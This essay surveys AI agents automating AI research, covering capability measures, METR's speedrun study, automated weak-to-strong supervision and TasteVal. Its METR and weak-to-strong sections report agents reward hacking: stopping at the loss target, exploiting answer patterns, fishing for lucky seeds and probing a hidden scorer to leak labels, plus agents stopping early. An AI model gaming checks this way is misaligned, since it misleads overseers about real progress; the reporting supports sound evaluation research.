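# AI Systems That Carry Out Experiments and Their Effect on the Pace of AI Progress

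## Experiments, theory and the measurement of AI progress

AI systems can now do a good deal of scientific research. They write the code for computational experiments, run them and analyse the results. Some direct robots in chemistry and biology laboratories, while others prove theorems or design algorithms. Much of this work is aimed at improving AI itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which they did not do even a year earlier. If AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI, progress could become self-reinforcing. How far that goes depends on how much of the research process can be shortened by fast, cheap thinking, since some parts will take as long as before.

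### The research cycle

An empirical project usually follows a cycle. Someone picks a question, forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment that could disprove it, builds and runs the experiment, and interprets the result, which tends to suggest the next question.

A team that trains language models might suspect that removing duplicate web pages from the training data would give a better model. To test this, the team has to choose the question over many others and decide how large a model to train, what to compare it with and how many times to repeat the run. It then has to write the filter and the training script and fix the bugs. All of this is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis in research, whether people or AI systems do it. The run itself takes hours or weeks, during which the team mostly waits. It uses research compute, which is the computing power used for experiments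 rather than for serving users or final training runs. Afterwards, the team examines the results and decides whether a gain of, say, half a percent is real, which is also cognitive labour.

A biology laboratory relies on incubators, microscopes and reagents instead of chips, and its waits are harder to shorten by spending more. Human cells in a dish divide roughly once a day, regardless of how many people work on the experiment. Computing also has waits. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more, and new chips depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If a ten-week project consists of six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of running, a researcher who thinks and codes ten times faster still needs a little under five weeks, because the runs take as long as before.

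### Theory, simulation and experiment

Kinds of research differ a lot in how much thinking, equipment and waiting they need. Theoretical work, meaning derivation and proof, needs almost nothing except thinking. A mathematician works out what follows from a set of premises, and if every step is valid, the conclusion holds without any measurement.

In a simulation, the researcher knows or assumes the rules, and a computer works out their consequences, such as how air flows over a wing or whether a crystal that nobody has made would be stable. Simulations use compute, and their results are only as accurate as the equations they use.

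Simulations and experiments in code both run on computers, but a simulation stands in for something else, as a simulated wing does for a real one. When a team trains and tests a neural network, it is studying the network itself, so the result is a measurement that doesn't need to be checked against nature later, though results from a small network may not apply to a large one. Experiments on physical matter need apparatus, materials and time, and their sensors and samples introduce noise. Self-driving laboratories, where software chooses each experiment and robots perform it, remove people from the process but don't shorten the chemical reactions.

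Machine learning, the branch of AI behind all current language models, consists mostly of experiments in code. Developers choose a training recipe, which includes the data, the network's architecture and the settings of the algorithm that adjusts the network's internal numbers. They can derive some properties of a recipe on paper, such as how many operations a training step takes or how much memory it needs, but they cannot derive how capable the resulting model will be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, hints at why. He writes that AI developers use many techniques, but that these mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data. Nobody programs the model's abilities in, and no equation describes the data, which is a large part of what people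 have written down.

Developers train small models with several recipes, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to the size they care about. Much of what follows depends on how well this works. Chan and colleagues point out that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible, and that more research could improve it. They also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. If the warning is right, experiments have to grow along with the models, and a lab full of highly capable automated researchers would spend much of its time waiting for chips.

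### Which parts of science resist automation

Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, offer a useful way to sort research tasks. They name four things that make a task hard to automate:

- Poor inputs. Picking a research question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding calls, which are scattered and often unreliable.
- Computational complexity. The space of possible experiments grows exponentially with the number of choices, so a search for the best one can become intractable.
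- Hardware. Recording from inside a brain takes dexterity that robots lack, and custom equipment can cost millions of dollars and be useless in the next field over.
- Subjective goals. Choosing between two scientific models can come down to preference, and a machine needs an objective that someone can spell out.

Data and search can trade off against each other. Programs that look for an equation to fit a dataset used to rely on brute-force or evolutionary search, which is slow. Once large datasets became cheap, researchers could switch to learning algorithms that need more data and much less search.

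As one would expect from this account, the successes up to 2024 were in generating hypotheses from large databases, designing experiments, collecting data and doing statistics. Data collection mattered especially because it is slow and expensive, and the later steps have to wait for it. A few systems already worked in a closed loop, designing an experiment, performing it and learning from the result. The robot scientist Adam, for instance, worked out which genes in yeast code for certain enzymes. But in each case people had set the limits of the search, and in some simulation studies, choosing experimental conditions at random worked better than choosing them by theory, because the theory was wrong.

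Musslick and colleagues also ask what science should automate. Prediction and control may be enough in applied work, where the aim is a drug or a material. In basic science the aim is understanding, and an accurate model that nobody can follow does little to provide it.

Over two years, some of the four obstacles have weakened more than others. Language models can now read messy inputs, and Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. The hardware obstacle seems to have weakened less. AI research is less affected by most of the obstacles because its inputs are digital, one data centre can run every experiment, and many of its goals can be measured numerically. The remaining obstacle is the size of the search, which takes up the compute.

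### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Telling whether AI research is speeding up requires a measure of its output. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls. If last year's best model took 100 units of computing power to train and a better training method now gets the same result with 20, efficiency has risen fivefold.

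The awkward part is "the same result". Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out within months or a few years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would its much weaker predecessor, while strong recent models would all ace an easy test, so neither exam separates the models that sit it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching tests together. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

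score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, a single fit to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, put everything on one scale.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · log F + b.

Here k is the gain from extra compute under a fixed recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, which share a recipe, gives an average estimate for k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, so efficiency doubled about every four and a half months.

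The estimate of sixfold a year is very uncertain. Separate estimates for the three generations range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because k is so uncertain. The newest generation yields a far higher rate than the other two, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their method also assumes that a better recipe helps equally at every scale, which they lacked the data to test.

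Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. A run with four times the chips and six times the algorithmic efficiency therefore has 24 times the effective compute. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the same scale. Better algorithms account for roughly 0.3 of that, and larger training runs presumably for most of the rest. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share somewhat higher, at perhaps 60% to 80%, and attributes the remainder to growth in training compute and spending on data. On either estimate, doubling the speed of algorithmic research would not double the speed of AI progress.

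### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a running version of the stitched scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Its zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores mean anything. These are some of the models that led the index or its non-reasoning branch when they came out:

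| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

The jump after mid-2024 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

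A model with a higher overall score may not be better in every field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it scored 170 on mathematics and only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Models with high scores can also fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its staff, not even the two at the top of its index.

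Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that calling a model a big leap requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. No measure of AI capability has that property, Lewis argues, though Epoch AI treats its scale as linear in theory. If Lewis is right, the ranking of models still holds, but the claim that the pace of progress more than doubled is weaker than it looks, because it compares points low on the scale with points higher up.

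Perplexity, a measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks, is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so it falls as models improve. OpenAI has published the figure for 13 of its models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that its logarithm has dropped about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. The top ECI scores showed no comparable acceleration up to June. The two measures need not agree, since OpenAI tested prediction on its own code and the ECI tests finished models on many subjects. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that perplexity also misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. These effects are large. Ivanov, in *At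 fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among downloadable reasoning models of equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models.

### What "a year of progress" means

Forecasters often talk about a year of AI progress happening in a month or a week. A year of progress here means how much AI improves in twelve months at the recent pace, which is about 14 points on the ECI, or slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

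Some writers use "a year of progress" to mean software progress alone. A year of software progress is a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, and with the stock of chips held fixed, it would raise capability by only about half as much as a normal year, going by the figures of Ho and colleagues. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research, and returns to research effort stayed at the levels estimated from past data with no other bottleneck, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress would then take about five weeks. Because their calculation concerns software, this is most safely read as a year of software progress.

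### Takeoff

The idea that AI could accelerate its own development dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

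Good's argument includes no estimate of how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before, or of how long the experiments take, so it gives a direction but no timetable. Takeoff is the current name for the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Its speed is a separate question from its date. AI could match experts in 2028 and take fifteen years to far exceed them, or match them only in 2045 and far exceed them within months. A trend line on the ECI helps estimate the date but is a much weaker guide to the speed, because it mostly covers years in which people did the research.

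## How AI agents run experiments in code

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open and edit files, run programs and read their output. When an experiment is a program, an agent can go through the whole research cycle without a person operating the computer.

### One cycle, step by step

The NanoGPT speedrun is a convenient example because its rules are simple and its history is public. Contestants train a small language model as fast as they can on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A run succeeds once the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, falls to 3.28 on a set of web text. Contestants may change anything else about the training method, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April (METR, 2026).

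In a study published in July, METR (2026) set six models to work on record number 78, which dates from March and takes about 86 seconds. Each agent received the record's code, 32 chips, tools for running several experiments at once and a scoring command it could use as often as it liked. It could spend up to $10,000 over five days, counting both the model's own running costs and the chips. One round went roughly as follows, taking OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the example:

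1. The agent reads the task and the starting code.
2. It proposes a change. GPT-5.5 looked at how long each training step took and found time to save in the part of the program that feeds text to the chips.
3. It edits the code, in this case rewriting how the program loads and packs the text.
4. It launches a training run, or several in parallel, and waits.
5. It reads the logs to see whether the loss reached 3.28 and how long that took.
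6. It keeps the change if the run was valid and faster, and otherwise returns to the last good version. Then it looks for another change.

This change saved about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of the program, most of them with small changes to settings. METR's software had to prompt the agents to continue because they often declared the job finished before trying very hard.

Unlike older kinds of automated search, an agent can read the logs of its experiments. An evolutionary search uses only the score, so it drops an idea that scores badly. An agent can find out from the logs that the run failed because the training updates grew out of control, then change a setting and try the same idea again. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this can produce good results from ideas that first appeared to fail.

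### Where the cycle breaks

Bugs are the most ordinary problem. Crashes show up in the logs, but a bug that invalidates a comparison without crashing the program may not. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days.

Noise can make useless changes look like improvements, because the agent keeps its best result. Suppose it tries 100 changes that have no effect, and chance alone moves each timing by about 0.3 seconds in either direction. The fastest of the 100 will then look about 0.75 seconds quicker than the starting code. This false gain of 0.9% is about as large as a typical human contribution to the speedrun. Averaging eight runs of every candidate would shrink it by a factor of √8, to about 0.3%, but would take eight times the compute.

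METR told its agents to explore with few runs and to confirm promising changes with eight. It then reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the steady progress that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded disappeared.

Agents can also cheat, or reward hack, by raising their score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 gained half a percent on the speedrun by stopping training as soon as the loss touched the target. GPT-5.5 gained about as much by freezing part of the network when the loss came within 0.001 of the target. Both tricks technically follow the rules, but they depend on the exact target and would be of little use to anyone training a different model. The speedrun's maintainer said he would reject both.

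### Speeding up training code

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gives every new model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports average speedups of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

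Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude has become superhuman at this part of research. It warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same program. The human figure covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

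On NanoGPT, people had already made the starting code more than thirty times faster in two years, so the agents' gains were small. After METR's checks, Opus 4.8 had improved the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

To compare such gains with human work, METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. If a(x) is the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the x at which

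a(x) = x / c.

The hard part is estimating c. Two prolific contributors told METR that six of their records, worth 9.8% together, had taken about 140 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled up its estimates because they were lower than what the contributors remembered. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

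At that price, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. The other four models ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Opus 4.8 the highest. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at around $250,000, so it concludes that agents working alone had so far contributed little to the speedrun. The horizons are uncertain because they depend on how much it is assumed to cost people to achieve a 1% improvement. At $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would drop to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

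The quality of the agents' ideas further reduces the value of their work. The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but these account for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked the new data loader but called most of the other ideas "fiddling with knobs", which helps this record but not other models.

The agents and the people also spent money differently. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes this partly to its set-up, in which the chips were always available. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

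The study may underestimate agents. Record 78 already contained work by AI, which leaves less for the next agent to find. METR didn't test people and agents working together, which may work better, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, code that experts have already revised many times is closer to what an AI company trains with than the slow program in Anthropic's test. The NanoGPT result is therefore the better guide to what an agent adds at the frontier, though NanoGPT is tiny compared with frontier models.

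### An open problem in AI safety

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem with more room for ideas. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small and weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the aim is for the strong model to do well despite its teacher's mistakes. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

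PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model scores no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the strong model's score.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

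Each agent had an isolated computer, code for training and running models, and the researchers' own versions of the earlier methods. The agents shared a forum for their findings and a store for their code. The correct labels stayed on a remote server, which returned only a score.

Some of the resulting methods are simple. One trains the student first on the half of the data where the teacher is most confident, then on all of it with smaller updates, and recovers 68% of the gap. One of the stranger methods picks training examples by how well the teacher's labels match the strong model's internal grouping of similar texts.

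The way the researchers organised the work made a large difference. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, all nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. Making the agents follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also worsened the results. Without a fixed workflow, they tended to try a small experiment first and run a full one only if it worked.

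The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 doesn't measure how much better the agents are at research. Two people can't work anywhere near the agents' 800 hours in a week, and these two were tuning existing methods. People also chose the problem and built the scoring, and Anthropic says it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

The methods also varied in how well they transferred to other tasks. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task, which was still twice the human baseline. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of eliciting the model's judgements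 caused this. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, and the agents had used a student model with only 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, where the task was to judge whether an answer was right, an agent noticed that the most common answer usually was. It had the strong model go by that and ignored the teacher.
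- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Some tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run, and built on whichever had been luckiest.
- Some changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted, so that the movement of the score gave away the correct label.

The researchers disqualified the entries they caught using shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work, because with a higher limit they rationed their submissions. Testing on harder data of the same kind didn't expose every shortcut, because some worked there too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets, and they expect the main difficulty in this kind of research to shift from having ideas to designing scores that agents can't game.

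A larger project followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reports that the agents found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable. On deception, they closed 85% of the distance to perfect behaviour, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours, while the agents could test and revise repeatedly, so this comparison, too, partly reflects effort.

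The more important advance over the April project is that the fixes held up on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked with. This is good evidence that automated research can produce fixes that work beyond one dataset, although even the largest of these models was far smaller than frontier models. Each of the ten failures also came with a way to measure it.

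### Training a model and writing a paper

PostTrainBench covers more of a developer's job. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. According to Epoch AI, an agent gets a small base model, one H100 and ten hours to improve the model by any method it chooses. It gets no starter code or human help and has to find or make its own training data. The final score is an average across four base models and seven tests, including mathematics, coding and health questions.

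In April 2026 the best agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored between 25% and 28%, according to Clark. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models that the agents trained scored 51%. Those developers are professional teams who presumably had far more than ten hours and one chip, so about half their score is a respectable result. The leading models are now considerably stronger than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so agents can probably do better today.

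*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published by Lu and colleagues in *Nature* in March 2026, describes a system that aimed to automate the whole research process. It generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote them up. One of the three papers the team submitted passed peer review at a workshop held at a top machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept.

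The acceptance shows that a machine can produce a paper that reviewers find good enough for a workshop. But workshops are less selective than the conferences that host them. Reviewers also normally read a paper without rerunning its code, so they can't tell whether a hidden bug produced the result. Passing review once is no sign that other researchers will build on the work.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares models over many tasks at once. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, in effect

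P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for benchmarks. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the newest figure in this table, and Clark the others:

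| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

The horizon used to double about every seven months. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

For much of 2026, METR's tests could not reliably measure the most capable models. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but few of them were very long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and by May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026),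 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

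The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A time horizon of a week doesn't mean that an agent works for a week, or that it can do everything a researcher does in one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human completion times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who knows the project. The older tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when their work is judged as a whole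 instead of by automatic tests. Research is messier than most of these tasks. For example, a NanoGPT contributor may spend twenty hours on an idea without knowing whether it will work, only to find that it doesn't. Time horizons also don't set a common budget for computing, which accounted for most of the cost in METR's speedrun study.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for horizons at 80% reliability on real work with the horizons METR's trend implies for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam calculated the implied horizons from the models' ECI scores, and that conversion may explain some of the gap but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

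METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these than on code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

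## How well AI systems choose and interpret experiments

When a researcher needed a week to code an experiment, a team could run most of the experiments it coded. Agents now do that work in hours, so a team can easily have more experiments ready than its chips can run. Anthropic says that in its own work, carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and the question becomes which experiments are worth running.

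Choosing experiments well has the same effect as having more chips. Suppose each experiment takes 100 GPU-hours (100 hours on one chip) and one in ten teaches the team something useful. The team then needs 1,000 GPU-hours on average for each useful result. If better choices raise the rate to one in five, the team needs only 500 and learns as much as it would have with twice the chips.

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It is hard to measure because most tests of AI agents also test coding ability. An agent that makes no progress on the NanoGPT speedrun may have had poor ideas or implemented a good one incorrectly.

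### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated research judgment from coding skill by giving the coding to someone else. They wrote eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could train on them. A ninth task, which they published but did not use in the test, shows the format. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool holds well over a billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so one of the researcher's many decisions is how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

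The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers. If the description leaves out something important, the coding agent returns it instead of supplying the missing detail. Two other models check that the descriptions contain no code and that the reports contain no advice. The model being tested then plans the next experiment.

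Each run gets a single H100 chip, 40 GPU-hours and at most five days. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. The researcher sees its score on one set of data, but the final result comes from another set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This baseline is demanding because each model's figure is an average of six runs per task.

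### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental compute a researcher needs than the expert baseline to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach score s / model's GPU-hours to reach score s,

where s is the final score of whichever run did worse. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 70 after 40 hours and the model passes 70 after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If instead the model spends all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks.

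A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. This is not equivalent to taking the same time on half as many chips, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

The formula stops working when a model is far from the expert's level. For instance, a model that has passed the expert's best score gets no credit for going further. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest in time, and convert the result into expert units. The figures for the newest models depend on this conversion.

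They also report a performance multiplier, which ignores speed. It sets a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the expert's final score at 1. These are some of the 20 models in the main comparison:

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
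| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost ($282 per run, compared with $9,123). The 95% interval for its multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary enormously between tasks and there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both include 1, so neither model is clearly better than the experts.

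The trend is more reliable than any single score. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0). When Jaffe and Sherburn varied the method in many ways, the typical estimate of the later doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. If the trend also holds in frontier AI development, adding it to existing growth models makes self-sustaining acceleration more likely and moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence earlier.

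Final scores show no such acceleration. The performance multiplier doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both results can be true because progress slows during a run. An hour of experiments improves the score a lot early on, but very little by the thirtieth hour. The same small gain in score might therefore move a weak model from the expert's one-hour result to the two-hour result, and a strong model from the ten-hour result to the forty-hour result. Steady gains in score then appear as accelerating savings in compute, which probably explains much of the acceleration here.

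The compute multiplier is the more useful measure for a company that wants to reach a known level of improvement sooner. If the company plans to continue until the improvements stop, the final score better indicates what it will end up with, and on that measure Opus 5.5 is only 14% ahead of the best human attempt.

### What the models do well and badly

Older models such as o1 tended to find one valid solution and spend the remaining hours adjusting its settings. Recent models keep finding improvements for longer. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

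Models are still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one early, while people usually changed one thing at a time. The models do surprisingly well despite this, and one reason may be that Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with unusually little noise in the scoring.

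More thinking also helps. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a version that had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Before seeing a result, it often wrote down a numerical prediction and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. This version was about 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one and cost 53% more to run, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain.

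Separating the researcher from the coder does not seem to have hurt the models' performance much. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84. Cheating, which affected many of the agents' results on other tasks, was rare here. An automated audit, with people checking whatever it flagged, found none in the final submissions of the four strongest models.

The clean scoring matters more, because ordinary research has no score that shows whether the work is on track. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the scoring rule throughout.

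Both models responded sensibly by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what the hidden test might contain. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data for testing, but scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

### Next steps in real research

Anthropic has some evidence from its researchers' ordinary work. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which they used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were shown the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It favored Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, over the researcher 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview,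 in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

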